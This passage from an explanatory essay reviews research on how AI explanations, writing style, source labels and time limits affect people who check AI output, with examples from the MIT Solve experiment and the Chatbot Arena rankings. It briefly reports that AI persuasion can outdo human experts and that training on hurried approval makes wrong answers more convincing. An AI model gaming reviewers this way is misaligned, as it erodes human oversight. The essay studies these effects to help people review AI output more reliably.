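An invented example shows how agreement can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose the AI rejects 20 proposals, 12 correctly and 8 mistakenly. An evaluator who sees only the verdicts follows 9 of the 12 correct rejections and 3 of the 8 mistaken ones. She agrees with the AI 60 percent of the time and gets 14 of the 20 decisions right. Now suppose she also reads the AI's reasons and is persuaded to follow a fourth mistaken rejection. Her agreement rises to 65 percent, but she gets only 13 decisions right. She has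 lost what the researchers would call a "productive override", a case in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

The paper's message changed considerably between versions, although the evaluators and proposals stayed the same. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), a conference version, emphasised that reasons influenced subjective judgments and that people need skill in working with AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* described the version with reasons as particularly effective because evaluators followed it more. This treats agreement as a sign of effectiveness, an easy mistake when a study mainly measures agreement. The conference version did include a supplementary comparison with ratings from external judges, in which evaluators given verdicts without reasons chose better proposals than either of the other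 groups.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) then reported that both AI conditions beat unaided screening and that reasons brought no further improvement. In the newest version, only verdicts without reasons beat unaided screening. The finding that reasons do not improve decisions has therefore been more stable than the finding that they cancel the benefit of the verdict. The small number of proposals is another reason for caution. The experiment covered 3,002 decisions, but the AI rejected only 28 proposals, and the result about wrongful rejections depends on those the panel would have kept.

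### Why reading reasons can feel like checking

Written reasons are harder to classify than a confident tone because they consist of claims about the proposal. An evaluator who reads them carefully is thinking about the proposal and may believe, with some justification, that she is on the central route. Suppose the AI writes that a team has never tested its device with patients and so can't know whether it works. The evaluator may find the argument sound because the conclusion follows from the premise, without checking whether the application contains trial results.

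The 2025 analysis supports the same conclusion. The persuasiveness of the AI's reasons and their consistency across the five criteria drove agreement with it, which Lane and colleagues interpret as people using coherence as a rule of thumb. One model had written all five assessments of the same application, so a misunderstanding could easily recur in each, even though their agreement makes them look like five pieces of evidence.

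Time may also have mattered. Five sets of reasons at 200 words each would take most people around four minutes to read, and evaluators had two and a half minutes for everything. Lane and colleagues found no difference in decision time between the conditions, so evaluators who read the reasons must have spent less time on the application, unless they skimmed both. The newest abstract describes the outcome as persuasive text replacing independent verification, which could happen even if the evaluator found the text merely plausible.

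Mouse-tracking data offer a little more support. Among evaluators who saw reasons for a rejection on factual grounds, those who clicked more while examining a proposal were more likely to overrule the AI. Looking further may have exposed mistakes, but because clicking was not randomly assigned, it may also be that people who already disagreed looked for support for their view.

Smooth text also convinces people for a more basic reason, because they can mistake fluency, the ease with which they read and process something, for truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the others at chance level.

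Some findings in fluency research have replicated better than others. Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, and many experiments have found that repetition also makes people more likely to believe it. The evidence that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully is much weaker. One well-known experiment suggested that people solved tricky mathematics problems better in an unclear font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. An organisation should not expect reviewers to check more just because the text is unpleasant to read.

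Applying findings about the colour of a short statement to the coherence of a 200-word argument is also a large extrapolation. Fluency plausibly explains part of the MIT Solve result, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect. The researchers also refer to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something. According to Wright, they suggest that a convincing rationale can leave evaluators feeling they understand a decision when they have only read a story about it.

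People are often persuaded by a large number of apparently relevant facts, which is also what a conscientious reviewer hopes to find in an explanation. Reviewers who try to protect themselves by watching for emotional or manipulative language would therefore miss most of what makes AI text persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and several lines of evidence indicated that their advantage came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length.

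### Neutral and persuasive explanations compared

The MIT Solve experiment compared reasons with no reasons, so it couldn't show whether a plainer style would have done less harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount, using a table of facts such as study time or education. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest read one the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty.

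Marusich and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). The explanations did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), though not in the expected order. A neutral explanation raised reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone. The increase for a persuasive explanation fell just short of significance, and an extremely persuasive one seemed to put some people off.

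People who saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. That helps explain why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy. The AI was right about 70 percent of the time, so following it 10 percentage points more often on right and wrong predictions alike would have raised accuracy by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. The rise in reliance may have been too small for such a gain to show. But the researchers' exploratory comparison of right and wrong predictions suggests that people with explanations were worse at telling the two apart.

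Telling a model to write plainly probably won't solve the problem, because the neutral explanations raised reliance at least as much as the persuasive ones. Persuasive language had its own drawbacks, though. People took longer to decide after reading the extreme version. About 23 percent of participants with persuasive explanations did better than the AI, compared with about 31 percent of those with a neutral explanation or none, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

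Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study from the University of Washington and Microsoft in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and lay participants that raises a similar concern about medical advice.

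However, the experiment by Marusich and colleagues has an important limit, which is that participants had nothing to check the explanation against. The facts in the table could suggest whether a student had passed, but neither they nor any explanation based on them could prove it. The evidence is more encouraging for the many reviewers who can check an explanation.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people decide whether to examine an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

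Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI's explanations saved people no effort. They could check the AI's work on a reading comprehension task by doing the task themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Both were equally demanding, so Vasconcelos was not surprised that people accepted the AI's decision instead of checking it.

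One can put the argument as a simple inequality. A reviewer checks an output when

p × L > c

where p is the chance she sees of the output being wrong, L is the loss if she passes an error, and c is the cost of checking. These quantities can be measured in minutes of work. Say the insurance reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the draft letter is wrong, that putting a mistake right later would take 30 minutes, and that finding clause 14.2 takes 2 minutes. The expected loss is 3 minutes, so she opens the policy. If the AI adds three smooth paragraphs on why the limit is thirty days, she may lower her estimate to 5 percent. The expected loss is then 1.5 minutes and she lets the letter go. But if the screen shows the clause itself beside the draft, checking takes a few seconds, and it is worth doing even at 5 percent.

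The example is invented, and people don't do this calculation in their heads, but it shows the difference between an explanation that makes checking easier and one that makes checking seem unnecessary. The MIT Solve reasons seem to have mostly done the latter. They gave evaluators more to read without making it easier to find the relevant part of the application.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations helped a great deal on one task. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 percent of the time.

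| Help from the AI | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answers did worse than the AI would have done alone, while those who also read a language model's explanations did better than the AI. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations helped people judge the answers and didn't simply increase their trust.

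A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the question, and a bad step may show her where the AI went wrong. But the outputs that Friedman and colleagues used were also self-contained, and people still missed many conclusions that contradicted the reasoning directly above them.

### Sources, inconsistencies and arguments on both sides

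*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of an answer help people rely on it only when it is right. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Some took a longer explanation as a reason to trust the answer, but participants also looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people then answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers were right, whether they came with an explanation, and whether they included clickable sources.

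Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. The effect of sources is much better for a reviewer. It also fits the argument about the effort of checking, since a link gives her a quick way to find out whether a claim is true.

A link helps only if it leads somewhere useful and the reviewer follows it. Kim and colleagues mention earlier research in which people rarely clicked on sources, and language models sometimes cite pages that don't support the claim or don't exist. Sources could then become one more peripheral cue. In the experiment, people who saw sources or explanations felt more confident in their answers and were less inclined to ask a follow-up question, so even helpful sources can end a search. Showing the passage itself, as with clause 14.2,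 removes the need to click if software copies the passage from the document rather than letting the model write it from memory.

Explanations helped people spot wrong answers when the explanations contained visible inconsistencies, meaning statements that couldn't all be true. An example would be a draft letter that gives the customer thirty days in one paragraph and two weeks in another. People relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. The result is promising, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency. These inconsistencies had arisen naturally, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight inconsistencies for the user. Software that did this reliably would be valuable, but a fluent model may well produce a wrong explanation with no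 contradiction in it.

Another approach is to give the reviewer opposing arguments. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023) reports an early experiment in which 80 people judged whether claims were true. People who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and faster, but they trusted the model too much when it was wrong. Other participants read one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. This reduced overreliance, presumably because each explanation gave people a reason to doubt the other. They were not significantly more accurate than people with a search engine, but with 16 people in each condition, the study could have detected only large differences.

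Later research has explored milder forms of this idea. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites evidence that showing the AI's two most likely answers, or a second opinion from another AI or a peer, can reduce overreliance in some situations. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers also suggest testing reasons for and against each proposal.

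Opposing arguments seem most useful for questions like MIT Solve's last criterion, where the reviewer must use judgment and a one-sided case can easily sway her. They are less useful when a document settles the question. A model could write equally good cases for a thirty-day and a fourteen-day cancellation limit, and the insurance reviewer would still have to read clause 14.2 to find out which is correct.

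## Removing style from comparisons: public voting on chatbots

When people judge AI answers partly by their style, an organisation can either use statistics to subtract the effect of style afterwards or change what people see before they judge. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots, is the best-known example of the statistical approach.

A visitor to Arena types in a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings. The site started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena. Arena reports more than 10 million users a month and over 82 million votes.

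Unlike the insurance reviewer, voters choose between two answers and needn't decide whether either is right. They may know the subject, since they asked the question, but a careless vote has no consequences for them, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that cues matter most when people have little at stake. For some questions, voters should also judge style. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that 26 percent of recent requests concerned coding and 7 percent mathematics, but 12 percent were for creative writing.

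### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena turns votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. Each chatbot has a single number for its strength, β, and the chance that chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2 depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ − β₂))

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives the stronger one a 62 percent chance. Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two chatbots that have never met can therefore be compared, provided they have faced some of the same opponents. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

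The model has no term for why an answer won. If voters like long answers, a chatbot that writes longer ones will get a higher β, just as it would if it were right more often.

### Style control

In 2024 some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, was doing surprisingly well, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site at the time, responded by adding four features of style to the model. These are an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each vote, the two answers' values f₁ and f₂ give

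z = normalise((f₁ − f₂) / (f₁ + f₂))

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before normalising, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The four z values then enter the formula beside the strengths:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−D)

D = (β₁ − β₂) + 0.249 × z(length) + 0.031 × z(lists) + 0.024 × z(headings) + 0.019 × z(bold)

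The regression estimates these four coefficients together with the strengths, so that style has, in effect, a rating of its own.

If two chatbots are equally strong and format their answers alike, but one answer is longer by one unit of the length feature, then D is 0.249 and the longer answer wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56 percent, of the votes. An answer that is two units longer wins 62 percent. If the answers are equally long but one has an extra unit of the list feature, that answer wins only 50.8 percent. LMSYS doesn't explain how it normalises the features, so readers can't convert the length units into numbers of words.

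On the chess-style scale, one unit of length corresponds to about 43 points. That is more than the 37 points that separated first place from twenty-seventh on the text leaderboard of 22 October 2026, as LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* reproduces it. The coefficient is from 2024, but LMArena found the effects of style fairly stable in its data up to July 2025.

The correction can reverse a ranking. If chatbot 1 wins 55 percent of its votes against chatbot 2, its apparent lead in strength is 0.20. But if its answers are always one unit longer, length adds 0.249 to that lead, so its corrected strength is 0.05 below chatbot 2's. With answers of equal length, it would be expected to win only 49 percent of the votes.

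### How the rankings moved

LMSYS published the ranks before and after the correction, for all questions and for a set of hard ones.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

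The small models fell furthest, which would make sense if they wrote like large models but were less accurate. But LMSYS had no answer key, so the table can't show that the corrected order is closer to how often each model is right. It shows only that votes depended on these features or on something correlated with them.

The site now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. LLM Reference describes the style-controlled version as the default view for text. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to showing rankings without style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently and the company wanted to study how. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes the use of style control on its rival voting site.

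Arena has since found biases unrelated to writing. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if another model from the same company, or the model itself, had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch announcement gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, but that score was for "an experimental chat version". After users began asking questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes on 8 April. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site,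 where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports Meta's reply that this was a chat-optimised version and that it experiments with many variants. The article adds that the site didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers were not told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

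The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in the published votes were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Style is therefore a likely reason for its success, but the votes can't prove it because the two versions may also have differed in substance.

The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* expanded the four features in the 2024 correction to include the number of emojis and a five-step scale of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. A developer who trains for votes can still find an appealing feature that nobody has measured. Training models on hurried human approval can make their wrong answers more convincing, because it rewards any answer that passes a quick check.

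Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the score if the models differ. Companies may still test several variants in private and release whichever they choose. Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release, which guards against a variant that scored well by chance. The preliminary label does not stop a company from picking the variant whose style voters like best.

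### Limits of a statistical correction

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. Nobody assigned the lengths at random, and a long answer may be long because it is thorough. For example, working through a problem step by step may both lengthen an answer and improve it. The regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length and underrate the model.

The published coefficients show one such mix-up. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. With length included, it fell to 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher figure included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient may in turn include the effects of thoroughness, accuracy or a friendly tone. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate these effects.

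A more basic limit for anyone who reviews AI output is that the correction comes after voters have seen the style and made their choices. Removing a bias from their votes doesn't add scrutiny that was missing. Suppose voters compare a long wrong answer with a short right one a thousand times and choose entirely by length. A perfect correction would remove the long answer's advantage and leave a tie. It couldn't show that the short answer was right, because no voter had checked.

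The correction also needs many votes, because it describes an average tendency. It can help an insurer with thousands of staff ratings choose between two AI systems, but it can't help a reviewer decide whether to accept or reject a single draft letter.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested how far human judges let style outweigh accuracy. They had models write answers with deliberate flaws and asked crowdworkers and experts to compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved language models' ratings but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers', so asking people for an accuracy score evidently doesn't ensure that they check accuracy.

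### Rewriting answers before review

An organisation that controls what its reviewers see can remove style before they judge. The insurer could have software convert every draft letter into the same short form, with one field for the cancellation limit and another for the clause that supports it. It could split the letter into separate claims for the reviewer to mark as right or wrong. If she has to choose between two drafts, it could make them the same length.

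Removing style from a draft can change its content. For example, a draft might say, "You have thirty days to cancel under clause 14.2, though I could not confirm that this applies to policies sold by phone." The short form may become "Limit: 30 days. Source: clause 14.2," which omits the doubt that should have made the reviewer check. Splitting a letter into claims can separate a promise from its condition. To equalise two drafts, the software must either cut material from one or pad the other with claims its writer never made.

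A rewriting model might also correct the thirty days to fourteen without flagging the change. The reviewer would then rightly approve the rewritten letter, and the customer would receive the original with the wrong limit. The simplest protection is to send the version that the reviewer approved. If the customer has to get the original, someone must check that too.

*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that asking a model for one style also changes other aspects of its style. For example, a model asked to be brief can sound less expert. The tests covered models' output, not reviewers' decisions, but they suggest that a template meant to remove one cue may introduce another.

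Several checks can show whether a rewrite kept the original's meaning. Ordinary software can compare the numbers, dates, names and clause references in the two versions, and flag any "not", "unless" or "may" that has disappeared. A person or a second model can then check that every claim in the rewrite follows from the original, which catches additions, and that every claim in the original appears in the rewrite, which catches omissions, including lost doubts and conditions. Because a second model can miss the same errors as the first, people should also compare a random sample. If they find no change of meaning in 300 pairs, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, since a rate of 1 percent would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time.

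It may be safer to avoid the rewrite by having the system fill in the form itself, including a field for anything it couldn't confirm. It may also be possible to stop the model from writing in the usual polished style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, traced much of that style to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. They measured the average difference in internal activity between models before and after this stage, and subtracted it while the models were writing. In 8 of 11 models, the rate at which one AI-text detector flagged the output then fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. The new text seemed relevant and coherent, but they didn't test whether people judged it more accurately.

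Plain writing alone may not be enough. Steyvers and colleagues tested shorter explanations and Marusich and colleagues tested neutral ones, but neither kind made people measurably better at judging answers. A reviewer who lacks the motive or means to check a draft will still lack it after the polish is removed, and may rely on another cue, such as the system's reputation. A template is more likely to help if it also shows the clause itself.

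### Hiding the source

An organisation can also remove the label that tells a reviewer whether a person or an AI system produced the work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the label's effect on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Half saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggested grade came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked what grade they would give.

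The study measured how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. When the suggested grade was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label. A regression analysis estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, which is the 22 percent increase that Goulas and colleagues report. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. So although teachers could work out the right grade by counting to four, they were more willing to let an unfairly low grade stand when it came from an AI system than when it came from a colleague.

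Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers' views of how able and responsible the AI grader was, but this explanation is less well established than the effect itself. Teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

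Hiding the label would have solved only a small part of the problem. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the harsh grade still gave grades that were 1.4 points from the fair one on average. All the teachers saw a suggested grade, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of that distance the suggestion caused, but the suggestion probably did more harm than the label. The stakes were low, as each teacher graded one invented exercise and earned a charity 50 cents.

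Labels can also favour human involvement over AI alone. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), by Yang, Bauer and colleagues, describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Some customers received investment advice from an AI system alone, and others received advice on which a human banker had the final say. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. The researchers attributed this to human involvement acting as a peripheral cue that made the advice more appealing, rather than to customers believing that the banker had improved it.

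Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, help to reconcile the two results. They gave more than 1,100 crowdworkers the same suggestions, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a group of people. Whether participants took the advice into account depended on how well they believed people and AI perform at the task. Those who did take it into account used it in much the same way under either label. If a label works through such beliefs, its effect will vary from one task to another, so an organisation can't allow for it with a fixed correction, but can avoid having to estimate it by hiding the source.

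Blinding works only if the reviewer can't guess who or what wrote a letter. A reviewer whose queue contains only AI drafts knows the source, so the insurer would have to mix in letters by its staff. Even then, the style might reveal the source. The best detector in the study by Anand and colleagues flagged 98.5 percent of texts by post-trained models, and an experienced reviewer may well recognise many such texts too. Blinding can also remove useful evidence. A reviewer who knows that the system often misreads time limits has a good reason to open the policy if told that the system wrote the letter.

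The bank's result also suggests that a customer will probably trust a letter more if it says a member of staff has checked it, whether or not the reviewer opened clause 14.2. Seeing the first reviewer's approval could sway a colleague doing a second check in the same way, so the insurer should hide it from her.

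## Time budgets: experiments on hurried and unhurried review

A reviewer who wants to check an answer still needs time. The insurance reviewer takes about two minutes to find clause 14.2, so if her time budget is forty seconds a letter, she will have to judge most letters by how they look. In the elaboration likelihood model, time is part of ability, so more time seems an obvious remedy for careless approval. But an organisation can change a reviewer's time in several ways. People often confuse these, though they should have different effects on her ability and motivation to check.

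| Measure | Example | Ability | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | She must decide within 60 seconds | Lower, if checking takes longer than that | Not directly, though a clock may suggest that speed matters most |
| Minimum time | The "accept" button stays inactive for the first 30 seconds of every item | Unchanged, unless she was rushing for some other reason | Unchanged, though she no longer gains time by accepting at once |
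| Forced pause | At certain moments she must wait 10 seconds before deciding | Unchanged | Unchanged by the wait itself, but a prompt shown with it may raise it |
| Time allotted by risk | She gets four minutes for a doubtful letter and thirty seconds for a routine one | Higher for some items, lower for the rest | Higher, if she knows why an item has extra time |

Experimenters often combine these measures, so it isn't always clear which of them produced a result.

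### The AI's answer as an anchor

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to start from it, adjust until they reach something plausible, and stop too early. Psychologists call this anchoring. Because adjusting takes effort, stopping early can be a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat an AI system's answer as an anchor and reason that people with more time should move further from it when it is wrong.

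In their model, a person choosing between two answers combines the facts of the case, the AI's answer and her prior expectation:

final odds = (odds from the facts)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An ideal reasoner would set all three exponents to 1. Anchoring means β is above 1, so the AI's answer counts for more than it should. Suppose the facts favour a fourteen-day limit by 3 to 1, the AI's answer favours thirty days by 2 to 1, and the reviewer has no prior expectation. With β = 1, the odds of thirty days are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and she correctly chooses fourteen. With β = 2, the odds are 1/3 × 2² = 4/3, and she wrongly accepts the AI's answer of thirty.

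Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, which only works if people have some reason to disagree. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students had passed a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. After 15 practice cases, in which the AI was right 85 percent of the time, they judged 36 more. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. The 36 cases were split into four blocks of nine, with time limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case, in random order.

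Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, disagreement stayed near 10 percent whatever the time. The extra time therefore seems to have helped people tell wrong predictions from right ones, rather than just making them more likely to disagree. However, the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was also wrong on about a quarter of those 28 cases, and people seldom objected even with more time, so the extra seconds helped mainly with mistakes they knew enough to recognise.

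The estimated gain of about 1 percentage point per second is rough. Its 95 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.8, and each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time allotment. Participants also had to stay on each case until its time ran out, so we can't tell from this whether reviewers who are free to move on would use extra time.

### More time where the AI is less confident

Few organisations can afford the longest allotment for every item, so Rastogi and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed total. The accuracy of a person working with an AI is

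P(AI right) × P(person agrees when it is right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person disagrees when it is wrong)

Anchoring raises the first term and lowers the second. Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, but the AI's confidence gives a hint. The researchers assumed that extra time never reduces accuracy on low-confidence cases and never improves it on high-confidence ones. If so, high-confidence cases should get the shortest time allowed and low-confidence cases all the rest. The proof is short because the assumption nearly implies the result, and the claim about high-confidence cases is doubtful for a reviewer who could use the extra time to open the policy. Rastogi and colleagues advise keeping some time for high-confidence cases, in case the confidence is misleading.

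They tested the rule on 479 people with 40 student cases, 20 of them low-confidence. The AI used only seven of the ten facts, so that participants had something to add. On its own, the AI was right 60 percent of the time.

| Group | Time per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
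| Random time | 10 or 25 s | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by confidence | 25 s if low, 10 s if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by confidence, with the confidence shown | 25 s if low, 10 s if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. The last column shows how strongly the AI's answer anchored people. Participants who never saw the answer got 61.8 percent of these cases right in 25 seconds, while those who saw it and had the same 25 seconds got 37.5 percent right, only about a point better than the equal-time group. Accuracy improved noticeably only when participants could also see whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

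The label alone may explain that improvement. No group saw the confidence labels with equal time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of time. In the later experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, doubtful wording lowered people's trust in an answer even though the time they had didn't change.

Allotting time by confidence without telling participants also made them less likely to agree with high-confidence answers. They agreed 84 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the equal-time and random-time groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people who spent most of their time on the AI's weakest answers came to think it was worse than it was. Showing participants the AI's confidence reduced this distrust.

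### Deadlines

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied what happens when people have less time. Participants prescribed medicines to aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms, with everything they needed on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, some participants saw a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The clock turned red at zero, but participants could keep working.

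| | No clock | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy with the AI's answer shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Time per puzzle with the AI's answer shown first | 76 s | 41 s |
| Overreliance with the AI's answer shown first | 41% | 59% |

Overreliance, which here means the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted, rose by 18 points. Accuracy fell by only 3, partly because hurried people still accepted the good recommendations and partly because an inferior medicine earned half marks. Hurried people worked almost twice as fast and scored nearly as well, but they accepted many more of the AI's mistakes, which a reviewer is there to catch. A manager who tracked only speed and accuracy would miss this and consider the clock a great success.

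People took 41 seconds on average when the clock allowed 60, so it sped up more than just the slowest. The faster pace also seems to have lasted. In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and those who had worked against the clock stayed fast after it was removed. Swaroop and colleagues don't know why. If reviewers behave the same way, they may not return to their old standard of checking after an insurer imposes a deadline for a busy month and then lifts it.

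Professionals also rely on AI more when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm done by the time limit. But in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. These reversals were no more frequent under the time limit, but they took the experts further from the true percentage, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. The comparison is imprecise because there were only about forty reversals in total.

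Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that an accurate AI made up for some of the accuracy people lost when they hurried. A faulty AI lowered their accuracy whether or not they were in a hurry, so removing a deadline isn't enough to protect reviewers from AI errors.

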